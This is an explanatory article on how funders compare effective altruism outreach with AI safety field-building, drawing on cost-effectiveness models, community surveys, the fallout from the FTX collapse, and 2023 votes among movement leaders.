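# Funding effective altruism outreach or AI safety field-building: the argument since 2023

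## The two kinds of outreach and how a funder can compare them

Effective altruism (EA) is the project of using evidence and reasoning to find what helps others most, and then doing it. The name also refers to the community that takes part in it. In *Effective Altruism*, the philosopher William MacAskill calls it a project rather than a set of moral commitments, so people who disagree about ethics can share it.

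AI safety is the work of reducing risks from advanced AI. Many people in EA consider some of these risks existential, meaning they could cause human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Funders who want more capable people working on AI safety have two main options. They can fund cause-general outreach, which introduces people to EA ideas and leaves open which problem they work on, or AI safety field-building, which recruits, trains and connects people specifically to work on AI safety. Funders call both capacity building, as opposed to grants for the work itself.

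### Why so many people in EA put AI first

People in EA usually compare problems by asking how large, how tractable (how far extra effort would help) and how neglected each one is. *Effective altruism in depth*, an introduction on the movement's main website, gives several examples. Mosquito nets can save a child's life for about $5,500, while governments of rich countries will often spend more than $1 million to save one. American factory farms raise nearly 10 billion land animals a year, and advocates have about $97 million a year to oppose the practice.

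The essay's argument about AI follows the same structure. The leading companies want to build systems that match or beat people at every task. If they succeed, technological progress could speed up dramatically. That could bring abundance, but it could also give a few people extreme power or leave people unable to control the systems. The effects would reach every later generation, which strengthens the argument for longtermists, who hold that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. The essay also presents AI alignment (getting AI systems to further human values) as neglected, estimating that a few thousand researchers work on it, while hundreds of thousands of people, possibly millions, are making AI more powerful.

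Tractability is harder to show, and some people in EA don't accept the rest of the case for AI safety. In the forum discussion *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety*, one commenter argued that AI safety would not stay neglected now that governments were hiring for it, and that nobody had shown it to be especially tractable.

Still, the community's priorities have shifted a lot since 2015, when global health and poverty led clearly in the first EA Survey. Pedersen and Moss's *EA Survey 2024* found that AI risks had caught up with global health, with 35% of roughly 1,850 respondents calling AI a top priority and 30% saying the same of global health. Highly engaged respondents rated AI higher than less engaged ones did. They also gave longtermist causes 38.9% of an imagined EA budget, against 29.7% among the less engaged. Funders can't tell from a survey of this kind whether involvement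 in EA turns people towards AI or whether people who already worry about AI stay longer.

### The organisations

A handful of names recur throughout the argument:

- Open Philanthropy, which took the name Coefficient Giving in 2025, is the largest funder of both kinds of outreach.
- The EA Infrastructure Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund are smaller funds that have pooled donors' money, the first mainly for EA community projects and the second largely for AI safety.
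- The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) runs the EA Global conferences and the EA Forum, and supports hundreds of local groups.
- 80,000 Hours gives career advice to people who want to work on pressing problems.
- BlueDot Impact, whose courses include *Technical AI Safety*, has trained more than 10,000 people online since 2022.
- Kairos supports AI safety student groups, through a programme that began inside CEA, and runs the research programme SPAR.
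- MATS runs a fellowship in which newcomers to AI safety work under experienced mentors.

Coefficient Giving takes applications for the two kinds of outreach through separate calls. *Capacity-building grants for AI risk* pays for training, mentorship, events, groups and media. *Funding for programs and events on global catastrophic risk* covers EA along with biosecurity, forecasting and related subjects.

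### What the money buys

Newcomers to EA often start with a course. CEA's free online course, *Intro to effective altruism*, lasts eight weeks and takes about three and a half hours a week, split between two hours of reading and a discussion among four to eight participants and a facilitator. The first week covers why effectiveness matters, the second covers global poverty and how much charities differ, and the third covers whether to care for animals as well as people. The course also covers pandemics, climate change and the participant's own career. University and city groups run similar courses, hold introductory events and keep interested people in touch with one another.

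Conferences come later for most people. They offer talks, workshops and many short meetings between attendees. Li, McCurdy and colleagues (2026), in *CEA is growing again*, count 2,943 people at EA Global events in 2025, and 769 graduates of CEA's online courses. An event open to every cause can still lean towards some of them. In the forum discussion about EA and AI safety, a global health worker passed on the organisers' estimate that about 10% of attendees at an upcoming EA Global in Boston would be focused on global health and development.

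AI safety groups look much like effective altruism groups from outside, but they have already chosen which problem to work on. MIT AI Alignment (MAIA), a student group that started in 2022, describes its introductory reading group in *Get Involved*. The reading group also lasts eight weeks. About ten students meet weekly with two facilitators over dinner, with no homework, and discuss where AI development is heading, the evidence that systems can pursue goals their makers did not intend, technical remedies, policy and careers. Students who then become members get an office, computing resources and weekly research discussions. Between semesters, MAIA helps run a bootcamp that teaches students who know some Python and linear algebra to replicate machine learning papers.

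BlueDot's technical course requires more background, since participants should already know roughly how developers train language models. The course takes 30 hours over six days or six weeks, and participants work in groups of about eight. They study how to find out what happens inside a model, test it for dangerous abilities and keep control of a system that nobody fully trusts.

The courses are followed by mentored fellowships, in which participants produce their own work. SPAR is part-time and remote, and pairs each participant with a mentor for a three-month project. It offered more than 130 projects in spring 2026. Pivotal Research's *Inside Pivotal* advertises a fully funded nine-week fellowship in London on technical or governance questions. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* offers a placement in which fellows investigate grants alongside the funder's staff instead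 of doing research.

The same person may well pass through several of these. Someone can take the EA course, join an AI safety group a year later and then do a fellowship, and all three organisers can truthfully count them among their alumni.

### A formula for the comparison

For a funder who cares only about AI risk, the choice comes down to one line of arithmetic:

$$\text{AI-related value per dollar}=\frac{N \times s \times k \times v \times t}{C}$$

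Here *N* is the number of people a programme reaches, *s* is the share of them who take up AI safety work, and *k* is the counterfactual share, the proportion of those who take it up who would not have done so without the programme. If ten members of a group take jobs in AI safety and six would have done so anyway, *k* is 40%. The average value of a year of their work is *v*, and *t* is the number of years they work before companies and governments make the decisions that determine how advanced AI turns out. The programme's cost is *C*.

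The closest precedent is a model built for the Center for AI Safety, a research and field-building nonprofit, and described in *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* (2023). It measures benefit in years of work by a research scientist of average ability on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making models resist inputs designed to fool them). Its simplest example is a $200,000 programme for ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist and would then work for 58 years, so the expected benefit is 1.16 years per student, or 11.6 for the programme. All 11.6 years count because the students would otherwise have worked on topics with no relevance to safety, so the programme produces 58 research years per million dollars.

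The full model adds many adjustments, some of them very large. For a $350,000 student group at a top university, the estimate falls from 980 research years to 50, or about 140 per million dollars, once the model adjusts for researchers' changing productivity, people leaving AI, and a judgement that research loses 20% of its value with each year of delay. The assumed relevance of the research matters even more, since two plausible views of it can produce results that differ by a factor of a thousand.

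The model includes no EA groups. Its closest example of a broad programme is the Atlas Fellowship, which taught reasoning skills, with some AI safety content, to selected high-school students. It scores 4.7 research years per million dollars. This is weak evidence against broad outreach, because Atlas was expensive ($9 million), its participants were young, and the modellers had not discussed their assumptions with its key organisers. The model also counts only technical safety research, which leaves out policy careers and every other cause.

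### An invented example

The example below compares two student groups that cost the same. All its numbers are made up, and one unit of value is a year of work by a typical AI safety recruit.

| | EA group | AI safety group |
|---|---|---|
| People reached | 150 | 100 |
| Share who take up AI safety work | 4% | 12% |
| Counterfactual share | 50% | 40% |
| Average value of a year's work | 1 | 1 |
| Years worked before the critical decisions | 4 | 5 |
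| Cost | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Value per $100,000 | 12 | 24 |

In this example, the decisions come six years from now. Recruits from the AI safety group need a year to find work in the field, and recruits from the EA group need two years because they first have to choose a cause.

The AI safety group scores twice as high as the EA group, but the inputs are too uncertain for that to be a safe margin. The two groups tie if 8% of the EA group's members go into AI safety instead of 4%. They also tie if the AI safety group's counterfactual share is 20%, as it might be if most of its members would have found the field through the news or a professor. The EA group scores higher if a year of work by one of its recruits is worth more than twice as much as a year by one of the other group's. Smaller errors can also combine to close the gap, since both groups score 18 if the EA recruits' work is worth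 1.5 times as much and the AI safety group's counterfactual share is 30%.

Changing the deadline affects the size of the AI safety group's lead but never reverses it in this example, because the EA recruits always start later. With three years left before the decisions, the lead grows from 2 to 3.2 times. With twenty years left, it shrinks to about 1.7 times.

The average value of a year's work is probably the hardest input to estimate. Kairos (2026) assumes that a few people account for much of the good a programme does, so it concentrates on its most promising participants. In the example, the EA group adds only three people to AI safety who would not otherwise have come. If one of them does work worth five times the typical recruit's, the group's score rises from 12 to 28, making it the higher of the two. Comparing any single pair of groups can therefore show very little about which kind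 is better. The value can also be negative. A commenter on Kairos's announcement worried that better safety work might let AI companies move faster.

Counterfactual shares are also hard to estimate. Li and colleagues say their counts track engagement with CEA's programmes and do not yet model counterfactual impact.

Most disputes since 2023 have each been about one input to the comparison. The collapse in late 2022 of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was a major EA donor, raised the question of how many people EA-branded outreach would still attract. Organisers at universities with both kinds of group could compare how many students each drew. Forecasts that advanced AI would arrive sooner reduced the number of years a recruit could be expected to contribute. The main defence of EA outreach in 2025 was that people who have learned to compare causes bring better judgement to AI,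 which makes each year of their work more valuable. By 2026, money was easier to get, so cost in dollars had become a poorer guide to what was scarce.

### Adding the other causes

EA outreach also sends people and donations to global health, animal welfare and pandemic prevention, which the formula leaves out. A funder can add this work as a separate term. Suppose six more members of the EA group go into those fields, half of them because of the group, and each works for the same four years. That adds 12 years of work. A funder who values those years as highly as years spent on AI safety would score the EA group at 24, the same as the other group. A funder who values them a tenth as much would score it at 13.2.

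*Building an Effective Altruism Community*, an older essay on the main EA website, describes how donors with different priorities can gain by sharing the cost of EA outreach. Alice cares most about poverty and Bob about animals. Each thinks a dollar spent on outreach does 60% as much for their own cause as a dollar given directly to that cause. If each gives a dollar to their own cause, each cause gets a dollar's worth of help, but if both give that dollar to outreach instead, each cause gets $1.20 worth.

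But the bargain requires a partner like Bob, and it fails if outreach does much less than half as much for either cause. The essay also recommends outreach to donors who expect to change their minds, since the people it brings in can move to a new problem when one appears. It concedes that this reason is much weaker for a donor who is already confident that one cause matters most. Such a donor might still do best by funding EA outreach, but only if it brings that cause more than direct spending would.

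## Before 2023: EA as the main source of AI safety recruits, and the first doubts

For most of the 2010s, people who worried about AI risk usually recruited others through EA. They taught students how to compare problems, and some of those students decided to work on AI risk. Open Philanthropy paid for much of this outreach, and in 2020 it tried to find out which parts had worked.

### The 2020 survey

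Eli Rose's *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (2021) describes 217 people who were doing or considering longtermist work. Many worked on AI or planned to, but others were in biosecurity, policy or community building, and a large group had not settled on a field.

Open Philanthropy found these people by asking well-connected advisers for names. It wanted people with especially valuable careers ahead of them who had come to the advisers' attention since mid-2017. They also had to know EA, or someone in its network, well enough not to find a long personal questionnaire strange. To illustrate how high the standard was, Open Philanthropy said an adviser should be willing to give up a $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation to prevent the person from being barred from the field forever. Of the 242 people invited, 217 replied, and each could claim $200 for answering the questionnaire,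 which probably took about three hours.

The survey measured influence in four ways. Respondents first listed, without prompting, whatever had most increased the good they expected to do, compared with peers of similar ability and background. They then picked their top four. Open Philanthropy counted how often each influence appeared anywhere in these answers and how often it made a top four. Next, respondents rated 34 named organisations, writings and meeting places. "Slightly helped" earned an influence 1 point, "helped" 3 and "helped a lot" 10, and anything that had hindered them received matching negative scores. Finally, they chose the three from this list that had helped most.

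Advisers also gave each respondent a confidential weight based on the expected value of that person's career. An answer from one person with a weight of 100 counted as much as the same answer from two people with weights of 50 each.

EA groups ranked first, or tied for first with 80,000 Hours, when respondents answered without prompting. When respondents were shown the list of 34, the groups ranked fourth or seventh, depending on the measure. Open Philanthropy, which ran the survey, rose from 13th or 15th without prompting to first or second with it. Its staff suggested mostly ignoring its prompted ranking, because respondents knew who was running the survey and may have credited Open Philanthropy with its grantees' work. They also suspected that some respondents who were asked whether an organisation had helped them were instead saying whether they liked it.

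According to Rose, seven influences scored well across most of the measures: 80,000 Hours, CEA, EA groups, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and the writings of Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Peter Singer. Bostrom and Yudkowsky had both written at length about the dangers of AI, so the list includes both EA outreach and direct arguments about the risk.

Rose credits university groups with 64% of the points that EA groups earned, or 76% after weighting. Just four universities (Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard) had 44% of the points, or 53% after weighting. Their groups were older than most, and a fair number of respondents had founded or run the groups they praised. The scores also leave out what each group cost, so a funder can't use them to judge where the next dollar would do the most good.

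### Why the sample favoured EA

A funder that asks its own network for names will hear mostly about people the network knows. As an invented example, suppose 500 people had entered the field through EA and 500 by other routes. If the advisers knew 40% of the first group and 10% of the second, they would name 200 people from EA and 50 from elsewhere. EA would then appear to have supplied 80% of recruits when it had supplied half. The actual selection had this kind of bias because it favoured people familiar with EA. Rose found that respondents were far more engaged in EA than people who took the public EA Survey that year, and attributed the difference to the selection process.

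The survey also mostly reached people for whom things had gone well. Anyone an EA group had put off entirely was unlikely to be on an adviser's list, so Rose expected the answers to show little about how many people the community repelled. None of the four measures adjusts for the counterfactual share either.

Open Philanthropy calculated from the survey respondents' ages that half of them had encountered EA or related ideas by 2015, and Rose thought most of the effects they reported dated from 2015 to 2018. The survey is good evidence that EA outreach had helped produce people whom Open Philanthropy valued highly. But because few programmes at the time recruited students specifically for AI safety, it can't show whether outreach about AI would have produced more of them.

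### Students whom EA groups missed

By spring 2022, organisers at Stanford had reason to think that their EA group was missing suitable students. Stanford Effective Altruism had been adding AI events. When it used university email lists to advertise a Monday dinner with a speaker on AI alignment, many people the organisers had never met came. Some had already heard of the introductory EA course and decided not to apply. Meanwhile, some people felt at times that Stanford EA was only about AI.

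The organisers responded by splitting off a separate group, Stanford AI Alignment. Mukobi (2022) explains its first-year plan in *The Tree of Life*. The group would advertise across the university, through email lists and short talks at the start of classes, and offer free food and books at an introductory session. Interested students would then join a reading group. The most promising students who finished it would get regular one-to-one advice, weekly co-working sessions, and help finding jobs. Mukobi estimated that one organiser working ten hours a week could support 16 students in reading groups and five in the more intensive stage.

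The plan assumed that AI alignment was short of talented people, that many suitable students had never heard of it, and that they didn't need an EA outlook to do the work. Mukobi still wanted recruits with a decent level of altruism and responsibility, because some of the people a group trained might otherwise end up making AI more powerful. Mukobi answered the objection that the field needed a few exceptional people rather than many good ones by arguing that wide advertising would also reach more of the exceptional ones.

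The EA group at Georgia Tech ran a course on AI alignment for 33 students between February and April 2022. About 15 of them planned to work in AI safety afterwards, but that is weak evidence of how many would get jobs, or how many would have made the same plans without the course. A more informative figure is that about 30 of the 33 had never been involved with the EA group, although the group was less than a year old and may not have had time to reach them.

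These projects also depended on EA. An EA group created Georgia Tech's course, and Mukobi probably wouldn't have recommended the Stanford plan to a newer community unless it had an established EA group or at least four part-time organisers. In June 2023, Mukobi added that Stanford AI Alignment's first year had been quite successful but had diverged significantly from the plan.

### Too few jobs for a community?

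Other organisers doubted that a student community suited AI safety at all. Anthropic and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, had recently received about 100 applications for each technical research job. These organisers concluded that fewer than 1% of a group's members would find work in the field, so most of the effort spent building a community would be wasted. They wanted organisers to act more like recruiters, sending students to an existing online course and then to workshops shared between universities.

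The hiring figures are a poor guide to a member's chances. One person can apply for several jobs, and the figures cover only technical research at two employers. One reply pointed out that both employers listed few firm requirements, which invites applications from people with little hope of being hired. It also noted that general AI clubs do well on many campuses even though good AI jobs are hard to get.

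Still, the objection is right that an AI safety group has less to offer than an EA group to a member who can't find a place in the field, because the AI safety group has no other causes to suggest.

One proposed compromise was to keep the groups but spend less time on discussion. *AI safety groups should imitate career development clubs* argues that machine learning students are probably more interested in projects and building skills, and that demanding work makes talent easier to spot. Organisers at the University of Southern California tried a curriculum full of technical projects and attracted 30 students with strong machine learning backgrounds in the first semester.

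### Zabel's argument for leading with the risk

The Stanford organisers had changed their approach after seeing who came to dinner. Claire Zabel, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking for longtermist community growth and had managed the 2020 survey, reached a similar conclusion by a more general argument. She wrote it up in July 2022 as a memo for a retreat, a few months before FTX collapsed, and published it in June 2023. Zabel (2023), in *EA and Longtermism*, presents it as her own hypothesis and not as Open Philanthropy's position. The argument runs roughly as follows:

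1. Many people in EA now think that new technology, especially AI, could soon cause an existential catastrophe, and they expect to go on thinking so.
2. If they are right, the danger threatens people alive today. Someone who wants to protect their family and the things they have worked for already has enough reason to act, whatever they think of EA or longtermism.
3. EA and longtermism ask for more than that. EA asks people to reason with numbers about how to help strangers, and longtermism asks them to care about beings who may live in the very distant future.
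4. Some capable people find this too philosophical, or it just doesn't appeal to them. Outreach that starts with EA can lose them even though they might have worked on the risk.
5. Recruiters should therefore try starting with the risk itself.

Zabel also imagined people in EA waking up with no memory of their movement and then learning that existential risks might be close. She thought they would find inventing EA a needlessly complicated way to recruit help. Starting with EA had made more sense when the risks seemed remote, because few people without an unusual moral outlook would work on them. Since then, AI had advanced quickly, more credible people had voiced concern about it, and respected institutions had handled COVID-19 badly.

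She also thought it was a little dishonest to introduce people to EA while expecting them to end up working on one particular problem. Separate outreach might also reduce friction with people in global health and animal welfare, some of whom felt that the focus on existential risk was damaging their reputations.

She proposed keeping EA outreach strong but moving a medium-sized share of effort away from it for a few years, as an experiment.

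The strongest counterargument Zabel could think of to her own view was that she knew relatively few people working full-time on risks from AI and biotechnology who had come because of the risk alone. That had seemed truer to her in 2022 than it did by 2023. But recruiters had emphasised EA for years, so it was unsurprising that most recruits had come that way. Vanessa, who commented on Zabel's post, was one of the exceptions. She had made reducing AI risk her life's mission, but she wasn't a longtermist and doubted that she was an effective altruist. She was willing to recruit people who were just interested in the mathematics.

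Other commenters worried about what would happen if priorities changed. Jelle Donders pointed out that someone committed to finding the most important problem will work on existential risk for as long as it seems most important, whereas someone recruited to work on existential risk may not move when something else matters more. OllieBase suggested that if EA had settled on a simple message about effective charities in the early 2010s, it might have taken much longer to notice the risks from AI.

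This is a good reason to keep some EA outreach going, but a weaker reason to send every future AI safety researcher through it, since a field can benefit from having some people who compare causes without everyone doing so. Zabel herself doubted that existential risk would stop looking like a plausible top priority, though she accepted that its demands could one day conflict with those of EA, for example over the welfare of digital minds.

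David Nash had a different criticism, that Zabel hadn't gone far enough. He thought more people, especially senior professionals, were interested in AI safety or biosecurity than in existential risk as a category. Zabel agreed that some outreach should be that specific, but thought a broader label was still useful for introducing the background ideas.

Many EA organisations moved in the direction she had urged. Barnes (2023), in *Tom Barnes's Quick takes*, noticed them talking less about longtermism and more about global catastrophic risks. He thought the shift might bring in more resources but would make the community's thinking worse. By 2025 MacAskill was arguing that it had gone too far.

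### The cost of treating every cause equally

Zabel's argument was about who would respond to EA outreach. A separate problem is who should pay for it when recruits are worth more to some causes than to others. This problem existed before West (2024) described it that January in *Cause-Generality Is Hard If Some Causes Have Higher ROI*.

West assumes for the sake of argument that all causes matter equally. Even so, an extra graduate may do much more for one cause than for another, because some causes are short of workers while others are short of money or need people with particular training. For this reason, he thinks an ordinary university EA group is more useful to AI safety than to global health.

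Suppose it is worth spending $500 to bring an AI safety recruit to a conference but only $100 to bring a global health recruit. If the organisers spend $500 on everyone, they waste $400 on each global health recruit. If they spend $100 on everyone, they underinvest in AI safety, and the people working on it may stop coming. Any amount in between is too much for global health and too little for AI safety. The organisers could instead treat people differently according to their cause, perhaps with separate events, different ticket prices or a different bar for admission. West expected that to cause resentment and tempt some people to lie about their interests.

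He thought that AI safety money had historically subsidised EA outreach while other causes benefited without paying their share, and he wasn't sure that funders would let this continue. He also guessed that a dollar spent on outreach for all causes produced 30% to 90% as much labour for any one cause as a dollar spent on outreach for that cause alone. Donors who share costs, like Alice and Bob in the earlier example, gain or lose depending on where the true figure falls in that range. Their two dollars buy each cause the equivalent of $1.80 of specialised outreach at the top of the range and 60 cents at the bottom.

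In the comments on West's post, JP Addison disputed the guess itself. He argued that a specialised group might be better at supplying ordinary workers, but that an EA group was more likely to supply people who cared about the truth and were good at weighing trade-offs. He would also have worried that an AI safety group might mainly produce people who wanted to build AGI, but GPT-4 had made that concern less pressing. Owen Cotton-Barratt thought that even a donor who cared only about AI safety should spend something on EA outreach, because the first dollars would reach the people most receptive to it.

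Patrick Gruban compared the choice to a recruiter's. A company can take a booth at a university that specialises in its industry, or at a general careers fair at a top university. The specialised university may have more students with the right training, but the company might choose the top university because its students have greater potential and can adapt to more kinds of work. Gruban was thinking of people who might be many years from the peak of their careers, so the comparison is less useful to a funder that needs people in jobs soon.

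Gruban's comparison also gives EA groups an advantage they don't always have, because it puts the general fair at the better university. At Stanford, the EA group and the AI safety group recruited from the same students, so EA outreach there could bring in stronger people only if EA ideas attracted them or improved their judgement.

Accounts West heard from some organisers of AI safety groups might support this. The organisers said that the vast majority of their members had no interest in EA, yet a large fraction of those who went on to careers in AI safety were involved in it. EA may have been attracting the students most likely to pursue such careers. But involvement in EA may also have given them better access to jobs, since many of the field's employers and funders had come through EA themselves.

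## FTX, reputation and the leaders' votes of 2023

FTX, one of the world's largest cryptocurrency exchanges, collapsed within about ten days in early November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, took up EA ideas as a student after MacAskill visited MIT, and he gave heavily to EA causes once FTX made him rich. The Week's *What crypto’s collapse means for effective altruism and long-termism* says EA charities prospered along with him, and some were suddenly broke when his business failed. A year later, a jury convicted him of defrauding FTX's customers.

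Zabel had already warned that EA's philosophy puts some capable people off. After FTX collapsed, recruiters also had to consider whether the EA name did too. If it did, even a funder who thought EA ideas made people better at AI safety work would have a reason against funding EA outreach.

### What happened to EA's name

Rethink Priorities, the research organisation that runs the EA Survey, already had a questionnaire open when FTX failed. In December 2022 it worked with CEA to add questions about the crisis, and 1,312 people answered them. On average, they rated their satisfaction with the community 0.54 points lower on a ten-point scale than they remembered it being at the start of November. According to the comments on CEA's *How has FTX’s collapse affected public perception of EA?* (2023), 43% of the 951 people who rated both periods had become less satisfied, 53% had not changed and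 4% had become more satisfied.

People may misremember how they felt before a scandal. *EA Survey 2022* provides a comparison that doesn't rely on memory, though the respondents were different people. Average satisfaction was 7.26 in 2020 and 6.95 among those who took the 2022 survey after FTX collapsed.

The crisis made members doubt EA's institutions much more than its ideas. In the December survey, 58% said it had given them concerns about organisations such as CEA, Open Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours, and 55% had concerns about the community and its norms. Only 25% had concerns about EA's principles. Some 31% had lost substantial trust in EA's leaders or public figures, and 38% were less likely to associate themselves with EA in public.

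That last figure matters for recruitment, because groups rely on members to tell their friends. Rethink Priorities asked about it again a year later, and Moss, Elsey and Sleegers's *Updates on community health survey results* (2024) covers 398 people who answered between December 2023 and January 2024. By then 31% had stopped referring to "EA" while still promoting its ideas or projects, 15% had temporarily stopped promoting EA, and 6% had stopped for good. Satisfaction was 6.77, slightly lower than the 6.99 recorded just after the collapse.

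FTX was one of several reasons people gave for being dissatisfied. Of those who gave reasons, 13% named FTX as a very important one, while 22% named the way the community chooses its causes and 16% complained specifically of too much focus on AI, existential risk or longtermism. By the 2024 EA Survey, average satisfaction was back to 7.11, and 70% of respondents leaned towards agreeing that they would feel comfortable bringing a friend to EA spaces. These surveys miss people who left in disgust, so they probably understate the damage.

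Students seem to have noticed much less. Rethink Priorities interviewed people on university campuses between November 2022 and February 2023 and found 233 who had come across EA. Only 13 of them (5.6%) mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried when asked what EA meant or where they had first heard of it. In May 2023, CEA asked organisers of university groups how worried they were about their group's reputation on campus, and the average answer was 3.8 out of 10. Two organisers brought up FTX, and both said they hadn't seen any effect.

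One commenter on CEA's summary objected that the interviewers had asked the wrong question, since a student can think less of EA because of FTX and still define EA without mentioning FTX. Asking students directly whether they had any concerns about EA would have been a better test. The interviews also took place months before Bankman-Fried's trial put FTX back in the news.

Even so, the effect would have to be several times larger than 5.6% to change the comparison between the two kinds of student group. In the invented example from the first section, losing 6% of its members would lower the EA group's score from 12 to about 11.3, while the AI safety group's would stay at 24. The loss would matter more if the students who stayed away were the most promising.

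### The public, and the people nobody surveyed

Most of the public has never heard of EA, so FTX could hardly change their opinion of it. Rethink Priorities polled 4,890 American adults between July and September 2024 for the first wave of the Pulse project. *Pulse 2024* reports that nine of them alluded to FTX when they explained what EA was. All nine disliked EA, and they made up more than half of the respondents who knew of EA and viewed it negatively.

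For the second wave, Rethink Priorities polled about 5,600 American adults between February and April 2025. About 12% claimed to have heard of EA, but 8% claimed to have heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", a term the researchers had made up. From people's explanations of EA, the researchers estimated that 1–2% of adults really knew what it was. Between 65% and 70% of that group viewed it positively and 20–28% negatively. Among people who passed the stricter of the two tests of awareness, those who had also heard of FTX gave EA an average rating of 4.4, compared with 5.6 from those who hadn't.

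That gap is large, but it comes from only 56 to 112 people (1–2% of 5,600). People who have heard of FTX may also follow the news more closely or distrust the technology industry more, so FTX may not explain the whole gap. In any case, the share of adults who had heard of FTX fell from 19% to 16% between the two waves.

People unfamiliar with EA then read a short description of it, which mentioned charities, global poverty, factory farming and AI. Of these, 57% responded positively and 7% negatively. Support had fallen slightly since 2024, with the biggest drops among Republicans, older people and those with less formal education. By 2025, 67% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans liked the description.

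For an AI safety funder, the opinions of ordinary adults matter less than those of officials, machine learning researchers and employers. These groups are more likely to have heard of both EA and FTX, but nobody seems to have surveyed them at any scale. CEA had heard that people in policy were unusually alarmed by FTX, though it suspected that EA members in policy overestimated how much their colleagues cared. When a commenter asked about plans to survey AI researchers, academics in relevant fields or technology workers around San Francisco, CEA knew of none.

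Some anecdotes suggest more serious damage. Some friendly organisations told EA Netherlands that they didn't want to be publicly associated with it because the people they depended on, particularly in the United States, disliked the EA brand. A national poll would not pick this up, and one refusal by a government department or a large employer could harm AI safety more than several students skipping an introductory dinner.

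### The working group of March 2023

Alexander Berger of Open Philanthropy convened a group in March 2023 to discuss whether EA should do less outreach under its own name and more for particular causes. He invited Zabel and James Snowden, who each led a team at Open Philanthropy; Max Dalton and Nicole Ross of CEA; Niel Bowerman of 80,000 Hours; and MacAskill. Including Berger and the Open Philanthropy staff member who organised the meetings, the group had eight members, half of them from Open Philanthropy.

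The group met only twice. Members exchanged memos beforehand and gathered a little evidence on how FTX had affected EA's image, but found it harder than expected to identify disagreements that would change what anyone did. At the end, they voted anonymously on the ideas that had come up.

The main question was how far EA should shift its outreach towards individual causes. On the scale, 0 meant putting everything into EA framings, 5 meant no change and 10 meant putting everything into causes. Seven answers fell roughly between 6 and 8, and one person chose 3. So nearly everyone wanted a shift towards causes, at least as an experiment, but nobody wanted to abandon EA outreach. Several members worried about cutting programmes with a strong track record.

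They rated the damage to EA's brand from FTX and related events at 4.5 out of 10 on average, where 5 meant moderate damage and 10 meant catastrophic damage. No answer was below 3 or above 6. Other votes fit that middling judgement:

- Nobody wanted EA to stop using its name. Agreement with that idea ranged from 0 to 3 out of 10.
- Seven of the eight opposed ending grants to EA group organisers, and the eighth was neutral.
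- Seven agreed that Open Philanthropy should fund promising AI safety community projects generously, partly to learn what worked.
- Seven thought it best to avoid big media campaigns about EA for the foreseeable future.
- Everyone supported replacing one of CEA's three annual conferences with one on existential risk or AI, with an average of 7.9 out of 10.

The conference was the group's most concrete recommendation, and CEA began exploring it for the following year. Members supported it mainly because they would learn from trying it. They disagreed more about whether it would be a good permanent change, and they split three to five on whether CEA should make all its conferences cause-specific. They had the same split over renaming the EA Forum.

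An organiser at EA NYC, New York's EA group, objected that CEA's events team would probably run a better conference on existential risk than a new organisation could, and that a regional group with years of experience had similar advantages. If funders built everything for AI safety from scratch, they could lose organisations that had taken years to develop. The organiser also pointed out that nobody in the working group worked with newcomers day to day, whereas EA NYC staff had watched hundreds of people move between EA and particular causes.

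The ballot seems to have had little direct effect. Open Philanthropy's longtermist community team expected to spend proportionally more on particular causes and less on EA, but it had started moving that way before the group met. The votes are more useful as a record of the leaders' views, and they show that even after FTX most leaders favored reducing EA outreach rather than ending it.

### Forty-one leaders in August

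A larger group answered similar questions that summer. CEA had invited 45 people who worked on building EA and related fields to a gathering called the Meta Coordination Forum, and 41 of them answered a survey beforehand, mostly in early August 2023. They rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), with 4 as neutral.

| Statement | Average |
|---|---|
| AI safety work should include many more people who are not into EA | 5.7 |
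| Most EA outreach should discuss AI safety | 5.6 |
| Most AI safety outreach should not present EA ideas or assume EA frameworks | 5.4 |
| The top 20 universities should have separate EA and AI safety groups | 5.4 |
| We should focus more on building particular fields than on building EA | 4.72 |
| We should try to make some EA principles a core part of the AI safety field | 4.6 |
| Cause-specific conferences should replace all three EA Global-type events | 3.13 |

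The leaders wanted AI safety outreach that didn't depend on EA, but they still wanted EA outreach to include AI safety. Separate student groups would serve both aims, because students could learn about AI safety without hearing about EA, and the EA group could still cover AI safety.

They were much less sure about putting fields ahead of EA in general. The average of 4.72 was only slightly above neutral, and several respondents said their answer depended on who "we" meant, or that they were considering where the next bit of effort should go, not the ideal division. Their worries about mistakes also conflicted. Three people feared that EA would learn too little from FTX, and three that it would overreact to setbacks of that kind. Three others thought EA's resources might shift too far towards AI safety.

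One question bore directly on the value of leaving people's choice of cause open. The organisers asked how likely it was that some cause deserved more than 20% of the community's resources but was getting little attention. The 31 answers had a mean of 26% and a median of 10%, because a minority gave high estimates. Suggested causes included digital sentience, the governance of a world with AGI, and whole brain emulation (copying a mind into a computer). Three people declined to answer because the question was too vague. It gave no time frame, and whether something counts as a new cause depends on how broadly one defines the old ones.

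Even a 10% chance strengthens the case for keeping some EA outreach, but mainly for donors who might change causes themselves. Several of the candidates are also about AI, so an AI safety group with a broad curriculum might find them too.

These votes represent fewer independent opinions than there were voters. Berger and all six people he had invited to the working group were also on the forum's guest list. In a separate anonymous questionnaire, 23 respondents rated how far their organisation ended up deferring to Open Philanthropy on its priorities, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (totally). The average was 4.4, against 2.1 for CEA. When organisations partly take their priorities from the same funder, their agreement is weaker evidence that the funder is right. This deference also means that a change of mind at Open Philanthropy could shift the whole field's outreach without a vote.

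### What AI safety experts wanted

CEA staff also put some of these questions to people who would work alongside the recruits. Justen, Base and Li sent a survey to 54 AI safety experts at organisations such as OpenAI, DeepMind and Redwood Research, and 19 replied. Eight of them worked only on governance, eight only on technical questions, and three on both.

Most of the experts agreed that the top 20 universities should have separate EA and AI safety groups, but were unsure about the top 100. Most also thought that EA-branded organisations should generally drop the brand if they want to contribute to AI safety. They were divided on whether EA organisers should promote AI safety more than other EA ideas, and on whether EA's principles should be central to AI safety.

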